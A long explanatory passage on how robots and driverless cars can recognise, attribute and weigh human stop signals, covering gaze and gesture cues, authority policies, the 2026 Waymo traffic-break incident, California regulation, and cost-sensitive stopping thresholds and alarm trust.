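A weak signal can be useful if the robot has time to collect a lot of it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's faces while they watched a software agent perform a task imperfectly. They trained a neural network to estimate from the viewers' expressions how good or bad each event was for the task. The agent then used live facial reactions to improve its behaviour. The researchers also applied the network to a new setting, using it to evaluate a robot's movements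 as it handled objects.

Robots can learn from facial reactions even when they read them too unreliably to decide when to stop. Suppose a detector can tell a pleased face from a displeased one 55% of the time. A single reading is almost worthless, but if 101 people react independently to the same movement, the majority reading is right about 84% of the time. A robot could use this to learn over several weeks that people dislike arm swings at head height, but it can't collect 101 reactions before deciding whether to stop a swing that is about to hit someone.

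Such learning could still reduce the need for stop signals, because people would have less reason to interrupt a robot that has dropped a movement they dislike. But it would require filming people's faces for long periods. Of the 43 employees in the study behind the 2024 challenge, only 23 agreed to share their data, even in processed form. Benford and colleagues hope that robots can learn to respond to people's bodily cues without invasive monitoring.

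### What the person with the button noticed

The dance workshops show how much a human observer uses besides faces. In the scene that ended with an emergency stop, the team was testing the robot's movement before a dance, and the dancer had taken off their prostheses and leaned back to watch. The video transcript gives the order of events:

| Time before the stop | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds | The button operator shifts her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it sinks, and the man at the control software looks up from his screen |
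| 9 seconds | The dancer draws both arms in and glances at the operator, and the man at the software stands up |
| 2 seconds | The end of the arm, now at its highest point, turns and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 0 seconds | The arm comes close to the dancer's left thigh, and the operator presses the button |

The people in the room showed concern at least seven seconds before the arm turned towards the dancer. The operator pressed the button only when the arm approached the dancer's leg, so she seems to have relied on both the people's reactions and the robot's movement.

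She also knew that the dance had not started. The dancer later explained that a performer on stage chooses to take risks, while someone sitting back to watch does not. But when an arm bumped a dancer who was taking risks on purpose, software that read only the operator's face might have stopped the robot needlessly.

The robot had one advantage over her because its arm was replaying a recording, so the control software already had the whole path, including the turn towards the dancer's legs. If the software had also had a camera to locate the dancer, it could have predicted the near miss before the arm turned. The dancer's glance and drawn-in arms would then have been a reason to check the path again or slow down, even if those signals were too weak to justify a stop.

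People disagree about when to stop. While this was happening, the second dancer and the operator of the other robot glanced over, apparently unconcerned, and their robot kept moving. A team member said afterwards that three different people would all have had different stopping points. Anyone training software on scenes like this would have to decide whose stopping point to use, and there would be a stronger case for using that of the dancer on the cushions than most other people's.

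## Whom the signal is for and who may give it

A robot can correctly recognize a raised palm and still stop unnecessarily, because the person may be signalling to a bus driver, a child or a dog. The robot has to judge whom the signal is for, and then whether to accept a stop request from this person.

A signal meant for someone else can still be a reason for a robot to stop. Suppose a father sees a delivery robot coming and raises his palm to his small son, who is about to run in front of it. He isn't signalling to the robot, but he would be glad if it stopped. A man hailing a bus behind the robot doesn't care whether the robot stops. The robot needs to estimate whether the signaller wants it to stop, and the target of the gesture is strong but not conclusive evidence of that.

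### Cues to the target

People usually look at whoever they are addressing, so gaze can help a robot tell whether a signal is meant for it. This works well for a low robot at close range. A woman whose eyes are 1.5 metres above the ground looks down about 18 degrees to see the top of a half-metre robot three metres away, but looks roughly straight ahead to see a bus driver's face. At ten metres, the downward angle to the robot is only about 6 degrees. The difference is smaller still for cars. A pedestrian 50 metres ahead of two cars in neighbouring lanes turns their eyes only about 4 degrees to look from one to the other. Gaze can also mislead, since people tend to watch a moving machine whatever they are doing. The father may well glance at the robot while holding his palm towards his son.

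Body direction is coarser but easier to see from a distance, because a person's shoulders look narrower to the camera as they turn away. Distance also helps show whom a signal is for. A palm raised two metres from a delivery robot is probably meant for the robot, but one raised across the street probably isn't. For a car, the time until it reaches the person is a better measure than distance.

Timing can help a robot interpret a step backwards, and it may be the most useful cue for interpreting a raised hand. The robot can also get more evidence by slowing down slightly. Someone who wanted it to stop may then lower their arm or step past it, while someone hailing a bus will keep hailing.

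A spoken command can show whom it is for by naming the machine. Clérigo and colleagues tested voice commands that all begin with "car". They compare the word to a light version of a wake word because it separates commands to the vehicle from other talk. But "car" doesn't identify a particular car, and few pedestrians know what a robot is called.

### Combining the cues

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the person wants this machine to stop than if they don't. The figures below are assumptions for a delivery robot that sees a woman with a raised palm.

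| Cue | How often it occurs if she wants the robot to stop | How often it occurs otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks at the robot | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Her chest faces the robot | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| She is within three metres | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Her hand goes up just after the robot turns towards her | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| She says "robot" | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

Suppose one in four raised palms near this robot is a request for it to stop, which makes the initial odds 1 to 3. If the first four cues are all present, the robot multiplies the odds by 4 × 3 × 2 × 10 and gets 80 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Her silence barely changes these odds, because most people who want the robot to stop wouldn't say "robot".

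The result is less clear for the man hailing the bus. He stands close to the robot and his chest faces it because the bus is behind it, but he looks over the robot and doesn't time his gesture to its movement. These missing cues also have ratios, 20/80 for gaze and 50/95 for timing. The odds that he is signaling to the robot come to about 0.26 to 1, or 21%, which is low but not low enough to ignore if the robot is heavy or fast.

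Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the cues are independent, and gaze and body direction clearly aren't. People who look at a robot usually face it too, whatever their reason for looking. Without the timing cue, the woman's gaze, chest and distance give 89%. If her chest direction adds no information beyond her gaze, the correct figure is 73%. A neural network can avoid this double counting by learning from recordings how the cues occur together.

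Kollakidou and colleagues' network is of this kind. It detects whether someone is addressing a robot, and it was right 95.9% of the time for new people. If it is equally accurate for people who are and aren't addressing the robot, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 23, which would raise the initial 25% probability to 89%. Adding the timing cue would raise it to 99%. These figures are probably too optimistic here, because the people in the recordings who weren't addressing the robot were doing things like walking away, which is much easier to rule out than a palm raised to a bus.

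When several robots are present, a stop signal can fail because each one calculates that it was probably meant for another. Suppose five delivery robots pass in a row, and someone raises a palm that could equally be meant for any of them. Each robot correctly calculates a 20% chance that it is the one meant. If each stops only when that chance is above 50%, none of them stops, although the person certainly wanted one of them to. Robots that share an operator could solve this by pooling their estimates and all pausing until it is clear which one the person meant.

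Feedback lets people correct a machine that has mistaken whom a signal is for. In Clérigo and colleagues' design, the pedestrian wears an augmented-reality headset that shows what the system recognized and whether the car accepted the request. They point out that pedestrians have the reverse problem with messages on the outside of a vehicle, because they can't always tell whether "yielding" applies to them or to somebody nearby. The woman on the pavement has no headset, but a spoken "stopping for you" would tell her most of what she needs to know.

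### Three policies on authority

Once a machine detects that a signal is meant for it, it still needs a rule for whose signals to obey. It could obey only its registered users, give officials priority over everyone else, or let anyone stop it but let only authorized people start or redirect it.

| Signal | Registered users only | Officials first | Anyone may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger raises a palm | Carries on | Stops, unless an official waves it on | Stops |
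| An officer raises a palm | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| A stranger waves it forward | Stays where it is | Goes, unless an official objects | Stays where it is |
| An officer waves it forward | Stays where it is | Goes | Goes |

It makes sense for a robot to let only registered users steer it. FollowMe, the laboratory robot that follows one person around, would be useless if any passer-by could lead it away. But applying the same rule to stopping excludes people who have no other way to halt the machine, and it makes every stop depend on the robot recognizing the user.

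Software agents are a partial exception. A person has to be near a robot to raise a palm at it, but anyone can email the word "stop", so a spammer could halt an agent that obeyed such messages. An email agent also poses no physical danger to bystanders. It should therefore take stop commands from its owner or operator, though a complaint from someone it has just sent 200 messages would be a good reason to ask the owner whether to stop.

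Giving officials priority resolves conflicts between signals. If a police officer waves a car through a junction while a pedestrian on the corner holds up a palm, the car would follow the officer, who usually knows more about the traffic. But the machine has to recognize officials, and a uniform is hard to see at night and easy to imitate. A person can also have a good reason to contradict an officer, such as having seen a cyclist the officer hasn't noticed.

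This identification is less urgent if anyone may stop the machine, because permission to stop it doesn't include permission to give it other commands. A stranger who can only stop a delivery robot can't take it home, send it into the road or make it open its lid. A stranger's mistaken "stop" usually causes a delay, whereas a mistaken "go" can make the machine hit somebody. There is also less time to check a request to stop. A robot can take ten seconds to verify who wants it to move, but waiting that long before stopping may be dangerous. Some crane and railway rules already let anyone stop work for similar reasons.

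This policy can be combined with priority for officials, who would be among those allowed to restart or redirect the machine. Clérigo and colleagues instead let pedestrians ask a car to stop, slow down or proceed, but have the car check every request for safety and feasibility before acting. That check is essential for "proceed", but for "stop" it should be much lighter and mostly concern how to stop, since standing still can be dangerous. A car that halted in a freeway lane because someone at the roadside raised a palm could cause a crash, so it would do better to slow down and look for a place to pull over.

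### Strangers who stop a machine to harass someone

There are serious objections to letting anyone stop a robotaxi. Two men could stop one at night because a woman is alone inside, which could put her in danger. A protester or a bored teenager could also disrupt a whole service from the pavement.

A driverless car already has to stop for a stranger who stands in front of it, whatever its policy on gestures. Stopping for a raised palm as well makes harassment easier, because the harasser can stay out of the road and stop several cars from one spot. The policy should therefore limit how long a stranger's gesture can hold a car, and there are at least three ways to do that.

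One is remote review, in which the car stops and a staff member looks through its cameras to decide whether the reason is genuine. This need not be expensive. Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis and plans to have 20,000 within 14 months, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). If a stranger stopped every car once a day and each review took a minute, the present fleet would occupy an average of three reviewers around the clock, and the larger fleet 14. Busy hours would require more, and a reviewer who took several minutes to respond would be little help to a frightened passenger.

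A time limit is faster because it doesn't depend on staff. The car could obey a stranger's raised palm for perhaps 15 seconds, then leave if it detects no hazard. But the signaller may know about a hazard the cameras can't detect, such as a child under the car. When the limit expires, requesting a review would be safer than driving off automatically, at least if the person is still signalling. If the same person stops the car repeatedly, it could give their signal less weight each time.

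The strongest protection is to let a passenger who feels threatened tell the car to move off. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, already requires manufacturers to certify that passengers can communicate with remote staff when conditions endanger their safety, and the same link could carry this request. The car still mustn't hit anyone, so it may have to reverse or turn if people are standing in front of it. The request also shouldn't override a police officer, because a passenger could then use it to flee the police.

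Nobody knows how often strangers would abuse a stop gesture. An operator could find out fairly safely by trying one first on slow delivery robots, which carry no passengers, and counting how many stops are malicious.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco so that somebody could clear debris from the road. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, officers give the stop signal with their cars rather than their hands, by slowing down or weaving across the lanes, and everyone behind is supposed to stay behind.

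In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car approaching a stopped line of traffic, edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to its lane. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a much faster attempt, in which the car tried to speed past in the fast lane. Maxwell also describes it speeding past traffic, and says it used its turn signal at one point.

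The sources also disagree about the date. Potter gives Friday 6 November, Maxwell gives Tuesday 10 November, and Barmann says only "early last week", which would be about 9 or 10 November. The 6th is more likely, because Maxwell wrote before the Highway Patrol had commented, and a local television station shared the video on the 10th, so the later date may be that of the video rather than the incident.

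Waymo hasn't explained what went wrong, but the software may have tried to pass the patrol cars because it treated them as slow traffic. Barmann wonders whether a Waymo recognizes police only when their lights are flashing. The useful cues were the patrol cars, their unusual movement and all the other drivers stopped behind them, so better gesture recognition would not have helped. At first the signal was for everybody on that stretch of road. When an officer swerved into the gap the Waymo was aiming for, the timing made it clear that this car in particular should stay back.

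When the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November, its stated reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV mentioned the traffic break, but it also cited a case in which three Waymos entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to improve how its cars handle such zones. Barmann's headline suggests that the traffic break caused the ban, and Barmann's version of the quotation ends at "vehicles", which leaves out the construction zones.

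The traffic break matters more for Waymo's return to the freeways, for which the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. Waymo told ABC News that none of the incidents caused a collision or injury. It has also temporarily restricted its freeway service in other states.

### The legal duty to obey an officer

California law, as reproduced by FindLaw, makes it unlawful to "willfully" disobey a lawful order, signal or direction from a uniformed peace officer performing duties under the state's Vehicle Code. A traffic break is probably such a signal. It is less clear how software can willfully disobey anything, especially if it misinterpreted the signal.

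Other rules put the duty on the manufacturer instead. The California DMV's deployment rules require the manufacturer to certify that its driving system is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code, except when breaking a rule is necessary for someone's safety. An officer who observes an alleged violation can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review, as Maxwell explains. Potter found no report of a citation over the traffic break.

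The California DMV can respond more forcefully than a police officer. Its powers include restricting fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles may operate, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Since July 2026, California has also given officials ways to reach a driverless car without relying on its ability to understand them. The law, which FindLaw reproduces, covers police, firefighters, emergency dispatchers and other first responders:

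- A remote operator must answer the company's emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and be able to immobilize the car or move it as an official directs.
- Cars must have a two-way voice device that officials standing nearby can use to reach an operator, also within 30 seconds. Most heavy trucks are exempt.
- An official can send a message that closes an area because of an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, though the law doesn't require them to be out of it by then.

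These powers suit a fire or a stranded car better than a traffic break. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Officers clearing debris can't be expected to phone every robotaxi company whose cars might come up behind them, so a driverless car has to recognize this kind of signal by itself.

The deployment rules explicitly require following directions in only one situation. When a heavy driverless truck needs a detour, its remote staff must follow instructions from first responders and "traffic control personnel". The second group presumably includes people directing traffic at roadworks, who often aren't police officers. None of these provisions gives bystanders comparable power to direct a vehicle.

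International rules on automated driving are at an earlier stage. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty that most European countries have joined, requires road users to obey officials directing traffic, even when their instructions conflict with signs or traffic lights. A new UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to show through simulations, track tests and road trials that their vehicles follow traffic rules. UN News (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month after its adoption in June. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

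The regulation also requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. That standard could demand more than a list of official hand signals does. On Interstate 280, for example, a competent driver would have stayed behind the patrol cars even without knowing what a traffic break was.

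## Weighing a missed stop against a needless one

The delivery robot in the previous section estimated a 21% chance that the man hailing a bus wanted it to stop. If a missed stop and a needless one were equally bad, the robot should carry on. But a needless pause delays the robot by a few seconds, while rolling into someone who has asked it to stop could injure them, so 21% may be more than enough reason to stop.

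### The stopping threshold

Let *p* be the probability that somebody wants the machine to stop. Let *C*ₙ be the cost of a needless stop and *C*ₘ the cost of a missed one. If the machine stops, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*ₙ, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*. If it carries on, its expected cost is *pC*ₘ. It should therefore stop when *pC*ₘ is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*ₙ, or

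*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*ₙ/*C*ₘ

The left side is the odds that somebody wants a stop. The probability at which the two sides are equal is the stopping threshold, *C*ₙ/(*C*ₙ + *C*ₘ). If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The robot facing the man at the bus stop should halt if a missed stop is more than about four times as bad as a needless one.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule and gave the example of a bank that can be right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. He also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. One published table of loan costs listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

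The same mistake is easy to make with stops. A ten-second delay takes ten seconds whether or not anyone wanted it, so *C*ₘ should be the harm from carrying on minus the harm from the delay that carrying on avoids. If carrying on is 100 times as harmful as the delay, the subtraction hardly matters, because it lowers *C*ₘ only from 100 to 99. If carrying on is only twice as harmful, the subtraction lowers *C*ₘ from 2 to 1 and raises the threshold from 33% to 50%.

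### Why rare requests need stronger evidence

Even with a 1% threshold, the machine needs evidence before it stops, because the probability that somebody wants a stop usually starts far below 1%. Suppose somebody wants a stop in one of every 1,000 one-second windows. The prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence, are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence gives the updated odds, which must reach 1 to 100. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least 999/100, or about 10.

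The figure of one in 1,000 is an average over long uneventful stretches and a few tense moments. On an empty pavement at night, the prior might be one in 10,000, and the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 100 to justify stopping. If the robot has just turned sharply towards someone's legs, the prior might be one in 50, which is already above the threshold. The robot should then stop without waiting for a signal, which is roughly how a protective stop works.

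### Why a cautious threshold cannot rescue a weak detector

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or machine can distinguish two things that sometimes look alike. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of a scowl, which may be a threat or just concentration. Suppose a stop detector scores each one-second window, and the scores from windows in which nobody wants a stop form a bell curve centred on 0. The scores from windows in which somebody wants a stop form a second bell curve of the same width, centred further to the right. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("dee-prime").

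The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the height of the right-hand curve at *x* divided by the height of the left-hand one. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting this equal to the required likelihood ratio, *L*, gives the score at which the machine should stop:

*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*L*)/*d′*

*Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* uses a *d′* of 2 for illustration. With that value and an *L* of 10, the machine should stop at scores above 2.15. This threshold is slightly above the average score for wanted stops, so only 44% of them score high enough. About 1.6% of the other windows also do, and with 3,600 windows in an hour, that makes about 57 needless stops an hour.

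If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, the likelihood ratio required to stop falls to about 1. The machine then recognizes 84% of wanted stops but stops needlessly in 16% of windows. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger detectors.

| *d′* | Wanted stops caught (cost ratio 100) | Needless stops an hour | Wanted stops caught (cost ratio 1,000) | Needless stops an hour |
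|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9 | 69% | 1,111 |
| 2 | 44% | 57 | 84% | 571 |
| 3 | 77% | 42 | 93% | 240 |
| 4 | 92% | 18 | 98% | 82 |
| 5 | 98% | 6 | 99% | 22 |

The detector in the first row makes few needless stops at a cost ratio of 100 only because its evidence is rarely strong enough to act on. In practice, errors occur in consecutive windows, so 57 windows of needless stopping might be a dozen stops of several seconds each.

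Kollakidou and colleagues' network for detecting whether someone is addressing a robot would have a *d′* of about 3.5 if it were right 95.9% of the time both when someone was addressing the robot and when no one was. The baseline for detecting users' attempts to interrupt has an AUC of 0.70, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.7.

The rule picks the threshold that minimizes expected harm for whatever detector the machine has. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm and a missed stop as 100, a machine that never stops causes 360 units an hour. With a *d′* of 2, the rule reduces this to 258. But moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Catching 99% of wanted stops with this detector would mean stopping needlessly in 63% of windows. Catching 99% with only one needless stop an hour would require a *d′* of about 5.8.

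Accuracy is a poor measure here, as in the tests of people's reactions to robot mistakes, because a machine that never stops is right in 99.9% of windows, while the rule is right in 98.4%.

Developers often train a detector on recordings half of which contain a request to stop, so its scores are correct only if people want a stop half the time. Elkan shows how to convert such a probability to a different base rate. With one request per 1,000 windows, a score of 99% means a real probability of only 9%, and a 1% threshold on the real probability corresponds to a score of 91%. If a developer applied the 1% threshold to the raw score of a detector with a *d′* of 2, the machine would stop in about 90% of windows.

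### Combining independent channels

Adding a second detector can improve on a weak one. Suppose a camera image has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a simultaneous sound has a ratio of 3. Neither reaches the 10 needed to stop, but multiplied together they give 12, which does. As with gaze and body direction, this works only if the channels are independent, meaning that once we know whether the person wants a stop, an error in one channel doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

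Two independent channels, each with a *d′* of 2, have a combined *d′* of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. In the table, a missed stop counts as 100 times as bad as a needless one.

| Detector | Wanted stops caught | Needless stops an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 44% | 57 |
| Two independent channels | 73% | 47 |
| Three independent channels | 86% | 30 |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.5, which the software allows for | 56% | 57 |
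| Two channels with a correlation of 0.5, which the software ignores | 69% | 124 |

The last row shows the effect of double counting. In an extreme case, two programs analyse the same camera image. If each reports a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying them gives 16 and the robot stops, although the image only justifies 4. A camera and a microphone are less closely related but still not fully independent. Children playing near a robot may wave their arms while shouting "stop" at each other, which would produce false evidence of a stop request in both channels.

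According to Elkan, classifiers that assume independence usually produce probabilities that are too extreme, though they tend to rank cases correctly. He recommends finding the threshold for such a classifier by experiment. For a robot, that means choosing the threshold from recordings of real use, where needless stops can be counted, instead of relying on the formula.

The calculation also assumes that anyone who wants a stop uses both sound and gesture, but in both drone studies, participants combined the two in fewer than half of their interactions. Under that assumption, a typical second of silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1/7, so a clear palm gesture from a silent person may not be enough to stop the robot. Software that has learned how often people signal without speaking would give silence much less weight.

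### Waiting for more evidence

A machine with only one channel can take several readings. If someone holds up a palm for four seconds and the reading in each second is independent, four readings with a *d′* of 2 are as good as one with a *d′* of 4. If a missed stop counts as 100 times as bad as a needless one, the machine would then catch 92% of wanted stops instead of 44%, and it would stop in 0.5% of other windows instead of 1.6%. But at walking pace, it would travel more than five metres before it decided, plus its braking distance. That delay is acceptable if the person is across the street but not if they are two metres away.

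The machine can stop before the full four seconds have passed if it multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and stops as soon as the product reaches 10. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test. In the example, 44% of wanted stops reach that level after one second and at least 73% within two. Checking more often gives random errors more chances to push the product to 10, so the machine makes somewhat more needless stops than if it checked only at the end. It also has to discard old readings. Otherwise, an uneventful hour would count so heavily against a stop that a newly raised palm could not outweigh it.

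Correlated readings limit this remedy too. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, no amount of waiting raises *d′* above 2.8, a level two independent readings would reach in two seconds. Getting a different view, for instance by turning the camera, would work better.

### Slowing down as a middle action

Many machines can slow down instead of stopping or continuing at full speed. Slowing does less harm than a needless stop if nobody wanted the machine to stop, and it prevents some of the harm if somebody did. The harm values below are assumptions, in units of one needless stop.

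| Action | Somebody wants a stop | Nobody wants a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 |
| Slow down | 20 | 0.1 |
| Carry on | 100 | 0 |

Call the cost of slowing *s*₁ if somebody wants a stop and *s*₀ if nobody does. Comparing the expected costs of neighbouring actions gives two thresholds:

- Stop instead of slowing when *p*/(1 − *p*) > (*C*ₙ − *s*₀)/*s*₁. Here that is 0.9/20, or a probability of 4.3%.
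- Slow down instead of carrying on when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *s*₀/(*C*ₘ − *s*₁). Here that is 0.1/80, or a probability of 0.12%.

With a *d′* of 2 and one request per 1,000 windows, the machine now stops or slows for 81% of the people who want it to stop, though it stops fully at once for only 18%. Needless full stops fall from 57 an hour to about 7, but the machine spends about eight minutes of every hour moving slowly for no reason. With the same detector, its total penalty falls by about a third, from 258 units an hour to 167.

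Slowing also gives the robot more time to gather evidence. At half speed, it can observe for two seconds over the distance it would cover in one second at full speed. Many of the people it slowed for without stopping would still be holding up a palm a second later, which would give it grounds to stop.

The two thresholds leave room for a middle action only if *s*₁/*C*ₘ + *s*₀/*C*ₙ is less than 1. In the example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so slowing is clearly useful. If slowing prevented only 40% of the harm and were half as bad as a needless stop, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the machine should always either stop or carry on.

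Computer scientists have long studied a similar choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) discusses a rule that Chow published in 1970, under which a program can decline to classify something for a fixed penalty, *c*. If *c* is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the program answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between. A moving robot cannot decline in this sense, because it must either keep moving or stop while somebody reviews the case, and each option has its own penalty.

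*Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) allows for this, because its formulas let the loss from the middle action depend on the true situation. It applies them to oil exploration, where a company can invest, not invest or investigate further. Across eight illustrative oilfields, the minimum probability of oil that justified investing ranged from 20% to 65%. In one field, the middle action, further investigation, was the best choice only when the probability was between about 62% and 65%. A robot's thresholds should likewise depend on its situation.

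### Where the costs come from

The expected harm from a missed stop depends on what the machine could damage, how badly, and how likely that is if it continues. The downsides of a needless stop include lost time, the effort of restarting the machine, and any danger from standing still. The ratios in the table are rough assumptions.

| Machine | If it misses a stop | If it stops needlessly | Cost ratio | Threshold |
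|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner near a loose cable | Jammed brush | Half-cleaned floor | 5 | 17% |
| Car at 20 km/h in a side street | Injured pedestrian | A few seconds' delay | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Car at 110 km/h on a freeway | Injured person | Possible rear-end crash | 10 | 9% |
| Surgical robot with its instruments clear of tissue | Damaged organ | A few seconds' delay | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Surgical robot sealing a bleeding vessel | Damage to the wrong tissue | Continued bleeding | 2 | 33% |

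The two rows for the car differ more from each other than the row for the vacuum cleaner differs from the row for the car on the freeway. A threshold fixed at the factory would therefore be wrong much of the time, even for a single machine. Ideally, the surgical robot would detect which step of the operation it was in, or at least have a slower, safer way to interrupt delicate steps.

People seem to weigh mistakes by their consequences even when told to judge something narrower. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 participants image sequences from railway tracks in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants rated its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.1 for perfect detection, 78.8 for sequences with a false alarm (such as a highlighted safety vest), and 65.3 for sequences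 with a missed person. Müller notes that a miss could lead to a fatal collision, while a false alarm might only delay the train.

The difference depended strongly on where the missed person was. Ratings averaged 38.3 when that person was on the tracks right in front of the train and 80.1 when they were far away and off the tracks. Off the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only if the person or object was close to the train. The instructions had said that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people, so by that standard it was unfair to rate it lower when the missed person was in more danger. But the participants' instinct is a sound guide to setting *C*ₘ, which should be much higher for someone in the machine's path than for someone beside it.

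Their ratings are less helpful on timing. Missing a person in three of the ten images was rated about the same as missing them in all ten (61.7 and 62.1). For a machine that combines readings over time, a brief miss may be harmless, but a lasting one could be fatal. The participants also judged false alarms without riding in a train that repeatedly braked for safety vests, an experience that might have changed their view.

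Whoever sets the ratio may not be harmed by both kinds of error. A delivery company loses money with every needless stop, but a pedestrian suffers the injury from a missed one. A company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold for stopping too high unless fines, lawsuits or regulators made it pay for the injuries too.

### How false alarms and misses change people's behaviour

Repeated needless stops also do harm beyond that of each individual stop, because people change how they treat the machine. In the example with a *d′* of 2 and a cost ratio of 100, somebody wanted fewer than 3% of the machine's stops. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described the same problem in collision warnings for drivers. Engineers often accept many false alarms to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence,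 and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach" and links it to operators responding to alarms late or less often.

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

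Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to respond to this failure by pressing a key. One group had no alarm, and a second had a voice alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 48 of the 80 trials.

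When the alarm correctly signalled a failure, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average if their alarm was prone to misses and 1.69 seconds if it was prone to false alarms. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds, so false alarms made students respond to a correct warning more slowly than they would have with no alarm. False alarms also reduced reliance on the alarm. Students steered less accurately even while it was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses.

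That conclusion may partly reflect how noticeable the errors were. Dixon and colleagues point out that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Both kinds then reduced trust by similar amounts. Participants still complied more with a miss-prone aid and relied more on a false-alarm-prone one.

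A robot's operator sees every needless stop, because the robot stands still and the delivery is late. A missed stop is obvious to the pedestrian who had to jump aside, but the operator may never hear of it. Operators are therefore likely to conclude that their robots are too cautious, even when the robots miss more than half of the requests to stop.

Other findings are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) report a meta-analysis of 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated that an automated aid helps people if it is right more than 65% of the time (confidence interval 39% to 72%), and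 found no reliable link between the false-alarm rate and how much the aid helped.

The 65% figure is of little use for stop detectors, because a machine that never stops would easily exceed it. Rein and colleagues had a similar difficulty assessing an air traffic tool that warns when aircraft are on course to come too close. The tool passed comfortably if they counted every time it had correctly given no warning, and failed if they counted none.

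A poor detector may also reduce trust in a good one. In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two simulated drones, and an unreliable drone lowered their trust in, and use of, a perfectly reliable one. If this carries over to robots, a gesture recognizer that triggers needless stops could make staff take the same machine's protective stop less seriously.

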